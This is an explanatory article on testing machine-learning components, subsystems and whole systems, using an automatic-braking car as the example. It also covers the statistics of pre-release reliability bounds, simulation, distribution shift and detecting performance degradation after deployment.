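# Testing machine-learning components at several levels and monitoring them after deployment

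## Levels of testing and kinds of monitoring

Machine learning makes software from examples. To build a program that finds people in photographs, developers collect many photographs, pay workers to mark the people in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts a large mathematical function until its outputs agree with the marks. The resulting function is the model. It is usually part of a larger system, where sensors or databases supply its inputs and other software acts on its outputs, so that a vehicle slows down, for example, or a doctor orders a scan. Developers can test the model, the parts around it and the finished product. Once the product is in use, they can monitor whether it still performs as well as it did at release.

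*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) describes current testing as largely limited to model properties such as accuracy. This testing omits requirements that come from the surrounding product, such as speed and memory use, and the paper attributes failures in integration and operation to that omission. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that a robust model does not establish a robust product, because failures also start in the data, the preprocessing, the other software and the way an organisation deploys it. One practitioner told the researchers that failures are "rarely isolated to the model".

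### A car that brakes for pedestrians

For example, a car that brakes by itself when it is about to hit someone might have a camera that takes ten pictures a second. A pedestrian detector, which is a trained model, draws a rectangle around each person in each picture and gives it a confidence score. A tracker links the rectangles that show the same person from one picture to the next. Radar measures the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead. Ordinary software uses all this to calculate the time left before a collision and applies the brakes when that time runs short.

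The *component* is the detector. The *subsystem* is the detector, tracker and radar, with the data they exchange. The *system* is the whole braking car in traffic, including its driver, the road surface and the people crossing.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the design, requirements and tests of SMIRK, a system very similar to this car. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers built it to show a complete safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for its learned part. They deliberately kept the conditions easy, with a rural single-lane road, clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK sends the latest camera picture to the detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian,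 SMIRK runs two more checks before braking.

### What each level can reveal

A component test runs the detector on pictures that each have a *label*, meaning the correct answer, and counts the mismatches. SMIRK's detector marks each pedestrian with a rectangle. Its testers divide the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles by the total area the two cover, and accept a detection if the result is at least 0.5. A failure at this level is a misprediction. Every trained model makes some, so the requirements are stated as rates. For example, SMIRK's detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and must place those within 80 metres to the nearest half metre. These tests are easy to run in bulk, and one of SMIRK's used 139,526 pictures. Another broke the results down for distant, running and partly hidden pedestrians and for children, which can reveal a weakness in one group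 that a few dozen car trips would probably miss.

At the subsystem level, failure means that the braking software receives wrong or late information about what is ahead. A person may be missing, two people may be merged into one, or a speed may be out of date. There may be no single faulty part. For example, if the tracker suppresses phantom objects by ignoring anything that appears in fewer than three pictures, which is a sensible rule, the braking software receives no report of a child stepping out from behind a parked van until about three tenths of a second later, even though the detector and tracker both work as specified. SMIRK has similar dependencies. Its detector never receives the picture if the radar misses the object, and its estimate of the time to collision assumes that the car and pedestrian both keep a constant speed and direction. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning-Enabled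 Systems*, a talk on testing such products, Briand (2022) observed that research had focused on the model and largely neglected this level and the one above it.

System tests check whether the car does what it should. SMIRK's top requirement is that it brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so it can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking unnecessarily, which engineers call ghost braking. These failures differ in how well a driver can control them, which a set of labelled images doesn't show. Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but the easier one to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking.

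The US federal regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) contains a test at this level and will apply to most new cars built from 1 September 2029. A test car travelling at 10 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario, approaches a mannequin that crosses its path, stands still or walks ahead of it. The tests are run by day and in near darkness. In one scenario, a child-sized mannequin emerges from behind two parked cars. The car fails if it touches the mannequin. It also fails if it brakes sharply while driving at 80 km/h over a steel plate or between two stationary vehicles. The standard sets no error rate for the detector, and it excludes testing in rain or fog.

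Because runs like these take time, system tests cover few situations. SMIRK's testers listed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian type, position, speed, direction and car speed, then ran 25 of them, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. They added a second version of each test with small random changes.

The number of mispredictions does not determine the number of system failures, because some mispredictions are harmless and others are worse than their rate suggests. In SMIRK's component test, a rectangle that overlaps the true one by only 0.4 is an error, but if it surrounds a real person in the car's path, braking is still right. Misses, on the other hand, tend to come in runs, because neighbouring pictures share shadows and dark coats. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 7% of pictures would miss five in a row fewer than twice in a million sequences.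 Five missed pictures last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h covers almost ten metres. SMIRK therefore also requires that, in 99% of five-picture sequences, the detector miss a given pedestrian at most once.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Testers of conventional software work from a written specification, which gives the expected output for each test. A wrong output leads them to lines of code that a programmer can repair. For a trained model, Briand notes, there are "neither specifications nor code" in this sense. The data stands in for a specification. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) treats the training data as an encoding of the requirements. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect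 an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. Some learning algorithms do not readily satisfy that assumption.

Examples can also specify the wrong thing. The National Academies' report describes a classifier of bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background as its main evidence for a bear. The classifier would pass a test on photographs from the same collection, because they would have the same snow.

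The usual measure of a test suite's thoroughness, the share of code the tests execute, also works poorly for neural networks. Researchers have adapted it by counting how many of a network's internal units the test inputs activate, but Briand reports only a weak correlation between this coverage and the errors a network makes on natural inputs. Developers are left with an error rate on a sample, and they can't determine from the model itself what rate is good enough.

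Whether a detector's mistake causes harm depends on the system around the model, because a wrong rectangle hurts nobody until something acts on it. The textbook chapter *Safety* states the general rule that safety belongs to a system in its environment, and illustrates it with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safer. Making the detector more accurate is like thickening the walls. Lowering the car's speed near schools, or letting the radar trigger the brakes without the camera's agreement, is closer to adding a valve, though the radar change would cause more ghost braking.

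### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an *open-loop* test, the inputs are recordings, so missing a pedestrian in one picture does not change the next picture. In a *closed-loop* test, the model's outputs act on a real or simulated environment and so change its next inputs. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car brakes late and is closer when the next picture arrives. The person then fills more of the frame, and the detector may or may not recover in time. The US mannequin test and SMIRK's simulated drives are both closed-loop.

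Open-loop tests take fewer resources, but as Briand points out (under the names offline and online testing), they leave out the physics of the vehicle and the way small errors add up over time. Closed-loop tests in a simulator include both, but they need a lot of computing and their results are only as good as the simulation. The simulator already holds the position of every pedestrian, so nobody has to label the data. The choice between open and closed loop is partly independent of the three levels. Engineers can replay recorded camera and radar data through the whole subsystem in an open loop, but closing the loop around the detector always requires another component that turns rectangles into motion.

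### How the data change after release

All these tests make assumptions about the *operating conditions*, the situations in which people will use the car and how often each occurs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data that developers used to build and test the model and the data it receives in use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of shift. In the table, x is an input, y is its correct answer, and p is how often each occurs.

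| Type | What changes | What stays the same | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, p(x) | The correct answer for a given input, p(y given x) | Winter brings dark pictures of people in hooded coats. A person in a hood is still a pedestrian. |
| Label shift | How common each class is, p(y) | What each class looks like, p(x given y) | The car moves to a district where far more of the objects ahead are pedestrians, though they look as they did before. |
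| Concept drift | The correct answer for a given input, p(y given x) | The mix of inputs, p(x) | The manufacturer decides that riders of electric scooters count as pedestrians. The street looks the same, but "no pedestrian" has become the wrong answer for a rider. |

Real changes mix the types of shift, since a new district will also have different buildings and light. A shift can also be harmless. Hooded coats matter only if the detector was weak on them, which is likely if they were rare in training, because training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over rare ones. Label shift can raise the number of failures without changing the detector's miss rate. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand will miss ten times as many when there are ten times as many pedestrians. *Degradation*, a rise in errors or harm above the level accepted at release, is therefore distinct from shift,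 and Dolin and colleagues test for the two separately.

Shift is also the easier of the two to detect. A *drift detector*, a statistical test that compares recent inputs or outputs with a reference set, can detect that the pictures have become darker without needing the correct answers. It would miss the scooter case, because the pictures have not changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that without labels, developers can detect covariate shift but not a change in the relation between input and answer, and they cannot estimate the loss of accuracy unless they add assumptions about that relation.

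### Input monitors, performance monitoring and missing labels

An *input monitor* runs beside the model and checks whether its output for the current input can be relied on. SMIRK has two. One rejects pictures that look too different from the training data, and the other applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. On the 139,526 test pictures, the first monitor cut false detections from 711 to 20 but raised missed pedestrians from 191 to 212. This was an easy test, because the pictures were simulated and the decoys were spheres and cones, but it illustrates the tradeoff. The monitor guards against ghost braking, but when it rejects a real person, the car does not brake. The National Academies recommend a novelty detector for each learned component and another monitor that checks whether the car is still within its intended operating conditions. They also warn that error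 estimates for novelty detectors assume that future novelties will resemble those known today, which nobody can check before deployment.

*Performance monitoring* measures whether the deployed system still does as well as it did at release, based on the trend across thousands of trips. An input monitor, by contrast, must produce its result within a fraction of a second, while there is still time to act. Good results from one kind of monitoring do not guarantee good results from the other. After the change of policy on scooters, for example, every picture of a rider looks familiar, so the input monitor raises no alarm even though the error rate is climbing.

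Performance can be monitored after deployment by continuing to compare outputs with correct answers, as in the component test, but Dolin and colleagues note that labels are then "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". If the braking car, for example, drives past a person it failed to detect and nothing happens, no event marks the error, and someone would have to watch the video to find it. Watching costs money, and storing video of strangers in the street raises privacy problems. If the car brakes and stops short, the braking removes the evidence of whether a collision was coming. In medicine, the correct answer may arrive late, when a tumour that a model missed is found at the next examination.

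### Signals of degradation

Because labels are scarce, organisations use substitute signals, listed below from the most direct evidence of harm to the least. Signals near the top need little interpretation but appear after something has gone wrong. Those further down can appear earlier, but can also appear when nothing harmful has changed.

1. *Harm and near misses.* Collisions, injuries and stops with centimetres to spare are what everyone wants to prevent, and they are rare in any one fleet. Public records of them are patchy. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US standards institute NIST, heard from practitioners that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news happens to cover.

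2. *Labelled errors.* The manufacturer draws a sample of recent pictures, has people label them, and computes the error rate afresh. This measures the component directly, after whatever delay the labelling takes, and says less about the system.

3. *User reports and overrides.* Drivers complain about ghost braking, or press the accelerator to cancel it. They seldom notice a pedestrian whom the detector missed and who was never in danger. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they were unhappy.

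4. *Disagreement between models or sensors.* The radar reports an object on a collision course and the camera reports an empty road. One of them is wrong, and it takes no label to know that, though it may take one to find out which. When fog defeats the camera and a second camera-based model alike, they agree.

5. *Confidence.* A fall in the detector's average score may mean that it is meeting harder pictures. The scores are informative only if the detector is calibrated, so that detections scored at 0.99 are correct 99% of the time. Engineers establish calibration on data that they expect to resemble those in use, and a shift can undo it.

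6. *Input drift.* A drift detector finds that the pictures have become darker or the streets more crowded. Borg and colleagues kept a colour histogram of their data partly for such comparisons, since night-time pictures would stand out at once. Whether the detector does worse on them is a further question.

7. *Service faults.* Mud covers the camera, pictures arrive late, a computer restarts. Rao and colleagues class this as operational monitoring, apart from the question whether the system still works as intended, and a car with no service faults at all may still be missing pedestrians. Some faults do bear directly on safety, however. The braking standard in the eCFR requires the car to check continuously for malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused by a blocked sensor, and to show the driver a warning light when it finds one.

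## What tests before release can prove

To recognise degradation later, the manufacturer of the braking car first has to establish, mostly by testing, how often the car fails at release. Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim at most one dangerous miss in 10,000 encounters. An encounter is an occasion when a person is in the car's path, and a dangerous miss is one in which the car does not brake in time.

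### The zero-failure bound

Call the true rate of dangerous misses p. The car gets through one encounter safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. If a clean record of n encounters would be very unlikely for some value of p, the record counts as evidence against that value. With the customary threshold of 5%, the dividing line is

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

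The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For one miss in 10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 encounters. At one test-track run every five minutes, day and night, that would take about 15 weeks. SMIRK's testers selected 25 scenarios. By the same formula, 25 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

The 95% confidence level means that a car worse than the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular car meets the target, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

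The requirement of 30,000 encounters also assumes that the car misses nothing during the test. One miss raises it to about 47,000 encounters, and two raise it to about 63,000. A car that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss, and even one that is ten times better has only a 74% chance. The manufacturer therefore needs a car much better than the target to have a good chance of passing.

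The formula holds only if the encounters are independent, and 30,000 passes of the same mannequin in the same light are closer to one trial than to 30,000. The encounters must also match the operating conditions, since tests in daylight support claims only about daylight. Somebody must recognise every miss. The car must also stay the same throughout, so if engineers retrain the detector after encounter 20,000, the first 20,000 encounters don't count as trials of the car with the retrained detector.

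### Targets too small to test

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this calculation to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would require only a few million miles without one.

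Measuring the death rate is harder than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate it to within 20%, a fleet of 100 cars would have to cause 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, objected that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. That's true, but a fleet of that size is likely to consist of cars already sold, so the evidence would come after release. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles before we can trust the trend lines* (2025) says that even the 96 million passenger miles Waymo's driverless taxis had covered by late 2025 were far too few for a statistically valid result on deaths.

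Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate it would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers with one copy would expect to wait over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

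They also examined whether testers could reach the target faster by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

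A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long failure-free run after the repair can restore confidence. This matters for trained models because developers update them often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore calls for some road testing of every software version.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule of thumb for someone who has no evidence about a system except that it has run without failure. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). So after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of surviving the next 9,000.

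The limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can carry out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* to correct readers who had taken their 1993 paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. A determined test programme could show that the braking car meets its target of one miss in 10,000 encounters, but not that it meets a target stated in deaths per mile.

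### From the detector's score to the car's

Component tests are much cheaper than test drives, but the car's failure rate can't be calculated from the detector's miss rate alone, because it also depends on how the misses are correlated. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of pictures, and the car fails if this happens in five successive pictures during the critical half second. The probability of failure is 0.02 to the fifth power, or 3.2 in a billion, if the misses are independent, but 2% if they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses the pedestrian in either all five pictures or none.

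Real detectors fall somewhere in between. A simple way to describe this is by the probability that a miss follows a miss:

| Probability of a miss right after a miss | Probability of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 3.2 in a billion |
| 27% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 800 |
| 90% | 1 in 76 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 50 |

The detector's score is 2% in every row, but the car's failure rate varies by a factor of six million. Above a probability of about 27% in the first column, these runs of misses alone exceed the car's whole allowance. A component test on shuffled still pictures can't measure that probability, because it never includes five consecutive pictures of the same person.

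### Splitting a system target into component requirements

Engineers usually start with a tolerable failure rate for the whole system and divide it among the parts. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang et al., 2021) illustrates the procedure on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables.

They first listed the properties a mission should have, such as no collisions and a safe distance from the pipeline. For the data flowing between components, they then considered what would happen if it came too late, had the wrong value or did not come at all. For example, a wrong label passed from the object detector to the path planner could bring the vehicle too close to the pipeline. They arranged these chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures cause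 a system failure.

To use the tree, engineers also need a target for the whole system. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues favoured the safety record of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but warned that data on it may be lacking. Engineers then try out failure rates for the components until the system's rate meets the target, and retrain the model if it cannot achieve the rate assigned to it.

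The car's miss rate depends on how its parts combine. In SMIRK, the radar has to report an object and the detector has to confirm it, so a failure of either causes a miss. The car's miss rate is at most the sum of the parts' failure rates, whether or not their failures coincide. If the detector gets half of the car's allowance of one miss in 10,000 encounters, it may fail in at most one encounter in 20,000. Showing this takes 60,000 encounters without a failure, although engineers can run many of them on recordings.

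If the radar and camera can each trigger the brakes alone, the car misses a pedestrian only when both fail. If their failures are independent, the rates multiply, so when each channel fails once in 100 encounters, the car fails once in 10,000. Engineers could then test each channel with about 300 trials without a failure, or 600 in total, instead of testing the whole car with 30,000. But this works only if the failures are independent. A crouching child may be both a weak radar target and small in the camera image, and if the two channels always fail together, the car fails once in 100 encounters.

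Showing that failures are independent takes about as much testing as the engineers hoped to save by assuming it. Butler and Finelli give the example of separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version, so one version's failure is evidence that the input is difficult and that other versions will fail on it too.

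### Weighting errors by operating conditions

Once the detector has a target, engineers need to estimate its failure rate in use. The rate depends on the mix of pictures it will receive, as this invented example shows:

| Conditions | Miss rate | Share of pictures in a sunny city | Share in a rainy city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.5% | 90% | 60% |
| Dusk | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Rain at night | 20% | 2% | 10% |
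| All, weighted by share | | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Dong and colleagues apply the same calculation to much smaller groups of inputs. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate two quantities for each, the probability that an input in use will come from it (Op) and the model's error rate on inputs within it (λ). The overall error rate is the weighted sum

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

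The error rate within a cell measures local robustness, meaning how reliably the model still gives the correct answer when an input changes slightly. The method estimates this rate by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting the errors. It estimates how often inputs will fall in each cell by fitting a smooth curve to the recorded inputs.

The first trial used a toy problem with points in a square, which was divided into 62,500 cells. The ordinary test error was 1.8%. The average error over all cells was 0.30%, or 0.49% after weighting. Weighting raised the average because the errors lay near the border between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

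For photographs the number of cells is astronomical. Dong and colleagues therefore used a second neural network to compress each of the underwater vehicle's pictures from almost 200,000 numbers to eight, estimated the frequencies from the compressed versions, and tested a random sample of cells. The method makes seven assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct answers are at least some minimum distance apart, and the existing data reveal that distance.
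2. The data represent the operating conditions.
3. All inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
4. The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. All inputs within a cell are equally likely.
6. The estimates for the cells' frequencies and error rates are independent.
7. When engineers test only a sample of cells, the sampling causes nearly all of the uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second often fails, because developers tend to collect training data in balanced amounts rather than in the proportions of real use. They suggest reweighting the data or estimating the frequencies from inputs during operation.

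The fourth is more troubling because most cells contain no labelled example, so the method treats the model's own majority vote there as the correct answer. If the detector mistakes nearly every person in a hooded coat at night for a bin, the method counts "bin" as correct and the cell looks almost free of errors. The method can therefore miss large, consistent blind spots, the most dangerous kind. Dong and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest paying people to label such regions.

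A further difficulty for the braking car is that the result is an error rate per picture. Its definition treats successive pictures as independent, so it cannot distinguish between the rows of the table of five-picture runs. The result also covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave object position, detection timing and tracking to future work.

### Guaranteeing the model together with its monitor

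Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a trained model cannot meet the guarantee that safety requires on its own, because its failures are too easy to find. They propose guaranteeing the model and its input monitor as a pair. The pair may be safe even when the model is not, provided the monitor catches the model's failures. The pair would be perfectly safe but useless if the monitor rejected every input.

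The monitor uses the network's internal features, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Engineers record these features for many past inputs, group similar ones and draw a box around each group, keeping right and wrong decisions in separate boxes. The monitor accepts a new decision if its features fall in a box of right decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of wrong ones.

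The failure rate of the pair follows from the definition of conditional probability. If the model fails at rate p, and the monitor misses a share m of those failures, then

residual failure rate = p × m.

If a detector fails in one encounter in 1,000 and its monitor misses 10% of those failures, one encounter in 10,000 has an undetected failure. Multiplying the two rates does not assume independence, but the miss rate has to be the monitor's rate on the detector's real failures. If engineers instead measured a 1% miss rate on artificially blurred pictures, they would claim one undetected failure in 100,000 encounters. If the monitor actually misses 90% of the real failures, the true rate is nine in 10,000, which is 90 times worse. If it misses all of them, the rate is one in 1,000, the same as without a monitor.

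Such overlap is plausible because the monitor relies on features from the network it checks. If the network computes almost the same features for a person in a dark coat as for an empty road, the picture falls in a box of correctly recognised empty roads and the monitor accepts it.

Testing the model and monitor separately does not reduce the number of representative trials either. By the zero-failure bound, the monitor must catch about 3/m real failures, without missing any, to show that it misses less than a share m of failures. The model produces one failure per 1/p encounters, so collecting that many takes about 3/(p × m) encounters. In the example this is 30,000, the same as for testing the pair directly. Engineers save effort only if they have an easier source of failures that resemble those in use, such as labelled recordings.

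Responding to a warning can also cause harm. If the monitor rejects 5% of encounters, and the car's response (slowing down, for example) causes harm once in every 1,000 rejections, that adds five harmful events per 100,000 encounters, which is half the number of residual failures.

Bensalem and colleagues outline one statistical bound on the error within each box and another on how often future inputs will fall inside the boxes, but they leave combining them into the full guarantee to future work. If engineers expect the model to fail together with other components, they advise stating the guarantee for each input rather than as an average over all inputs.

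### Whether prior evidence can shorten the trials

The zero-failure bound ignores everything the engineers knew before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a cautious way to include it. The assessor states a confidence θ, before any road test, that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε, and also states a floor below which the rate cannot lie. Many different beliefs fit these statements, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. After a clean test, a probability of at least 95% that the failure rate is below p requires

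n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Given 90% confidence before testing that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers, the required test distance falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million. Given 90% confidence that the braking car misses at most one pedestrian in a million, the required number of test encounters falls from 30,000 to about 7,500.

A single miss can eliminate the reduction in testing. If the assessor has set the floor at one miss in a billion encounters, the full version of the formula requires about 120,000 encounters after one miss, far more than the 47,000 that the ordinary calculation requires. A nearly perfect car would hardly ever miss during a test, so the miss is strong evidence that the optimistic belief was wrong.

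The 90% also needs supporting evidence. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects will succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes in eight projects. Here, each success would be a car shown to miss at most one pedestrian in a million, which takes about three million encounters without a miss per car. Zhao and colleagues consider simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops the vehicle, a better source of evidence because engineers can verify them by conventional means. They reject basing safety claims on a decline in how often human test drivers take over control.

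### Whether simulation can replace real trials

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters cheaply, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated car. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, but observe that the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result can be trusted.

A more careful approach is to run the same scenes on the road and in simulation, measure the average difference, and use it to correct the results of many further simulated runs. If simulation is plentiful and its results have a correlation ρ with the real ones, the number of real runs needed falls by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter, and one of 0.9 by about four fifths. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired real drives with detailed reconstructions of them. With a correlation of 0.995, 138 paired runs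 through intersections gave as precise an estimate as 807 real runs alone.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports limits to such methods. In its tests on artificial data, more simulation made the estimate more precise only up to a limit that depended on the number of paired real trials. When the correlation was very high, a standard version of the correction frequently gave ranges that contained the true value less often than they should.

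The result for intersections also concerned the car's closest distance to other objects, which can be measured in every run, whereas hardly any run contains a dangerous miss. If the real runs contain no misses, engineers cannot calculate how well simulated misses predict real ones. To support the claim of one miss in 10,000, they then have to assume that the simulator is right about the rare cases or go back to testing the 30,000 encounters.

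## The statistics of detecting degradation after release

Suppose the braking car has passed its tests and is now on sale. Its cameras take more pictures than the manufacturer can store, but labels cost money, so the manufacturer wants to detect degradation from the pictures alone.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Imagine that 5% of the pictures contain a dark roadside shape too blurred to identify, and that the detector reports no pedestrian in any of them. If 2% of these shapes are people, the detector misses someone in 0.1% of all pictures. If 40% are people, it misses someone in 2% of all pictures. The pictures, the detector's outputs and its confidence scores are the same in both cases, so a monitor without labels raises alarms equally often in both. If engineers limit its false alarm rate to 5% in the first case, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting the problem in the second.

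Collecting more pictures does not help. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even someone who knows exactly how often each input occurs in use, and how inputs and correct answers were related before release, can't work out an arbitrary model's accuracy in use without an assumption that determines how inputs and correct answers are related in use. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar impossibility for models that output a set of candidate answers.

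Engineers can estimate a deployed model's performance from labelled test cases under either of two common assumptions. If only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), they can reweight the test cases to match the new mix, provided that the test data included every kind of input now in use. If only the frequency of each class has changed (label shift), they can reweight the test cases to match the new class frequencies.

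The two assumptions can give opposite results. Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, those for which the detector outputs "pedestrian" and those for which it outputs "no pedestrian". In the release test it output "pedestrian" for 550 of 1,000 objects, and in use it does so for 340 of 1,000.

| | Release test | In use, assuming covariate shift | In use, assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
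| "Pedestrian" outputs | 550 | 340 | 340 |
| False detections | 100 | 62 | 160 |
| Missed pedestrians | 50 | 73 | 20 |
| All errors | 150 | 135 | 180 |

Under covariate shift, "pedestrian" outputs are wrong as often as before, and so are "not pedestrian" outputs. Under label shift, the detector still misses 10% of pedestrians and mistakes 20% of other objects for pedestrians, so 340 "pedestrian" outputs imply that only 200 of the 1,000 objects are pedestrians. The total error rate falls under covariate shift and rises under label shift, while the number of missed pedestrians does the reverse. Garg and colleagues show that no method can be right in both cases, so even engineers who know that one of the two assumptions holds need outside knowledge to decide which.

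Methods that seem to avoid such assumptions make them implicitly. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases below it equals the test error rate. They then estimate the error rate after deployment as the share of new cases below that threshold. On image and language benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. However, it assumes that the threshold remains valid after deployment, and it would give the same estimate in both of the worlds with blurred shapes. Monitoring by disagreement between models has the same limitation, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers its guarantees only "under certain assumptions".

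The size of a shift in the inputs is also a poor guide to its harm. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model on Californian census data to predict income and applied it elsewhere. The average inputs shifted by similar amounts in Washington, DC and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

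### How many labels a test needs

With labels, the manufacturer can count errors. Suppose the detector was wrong on p₀ = 2% of pictures at release, and the manufacturer wants to notice a rise to p₁ = 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation for the number of labelled pictures is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 390,

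where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. At 20 labels a day, the test takes about 20 days. The manufacturer would expect about 8 errors if nothing had changed and 16 if the rate had doubled, and would raise an alarm at 13 or more.

| Rise in error rate | Labelled cases needed | Time at 20 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 36 | 2 days |
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 20 days |
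| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 70 days |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 80,000 | 11 years |

The last row shows the whole car's rate of dangerous misses doubling, from one to two in 10,000 encounters. Labelling at the same pace would take years to reveal this increase, although it can reveal a worse detector within weeks.

These times assume that the rise was already present when the test began. If it starts halfway through the 390 pictures, the test has only about a 40% chance of detecting it. Any delay in obtaining labels adds to the detection time. The labelled pictures must also be a random sample. If staff label only pictures taken when the car braked, for example, they will never find a pedestrian it failed to brake for.

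### The cost of looking every day

Few manufacturers would wait 20 days before looking at the results. But if they run a separate 5% test on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the 30 tests, leaving each with about 0.17%. Each test then needs about 830 labelled pictures instead of 390 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%.

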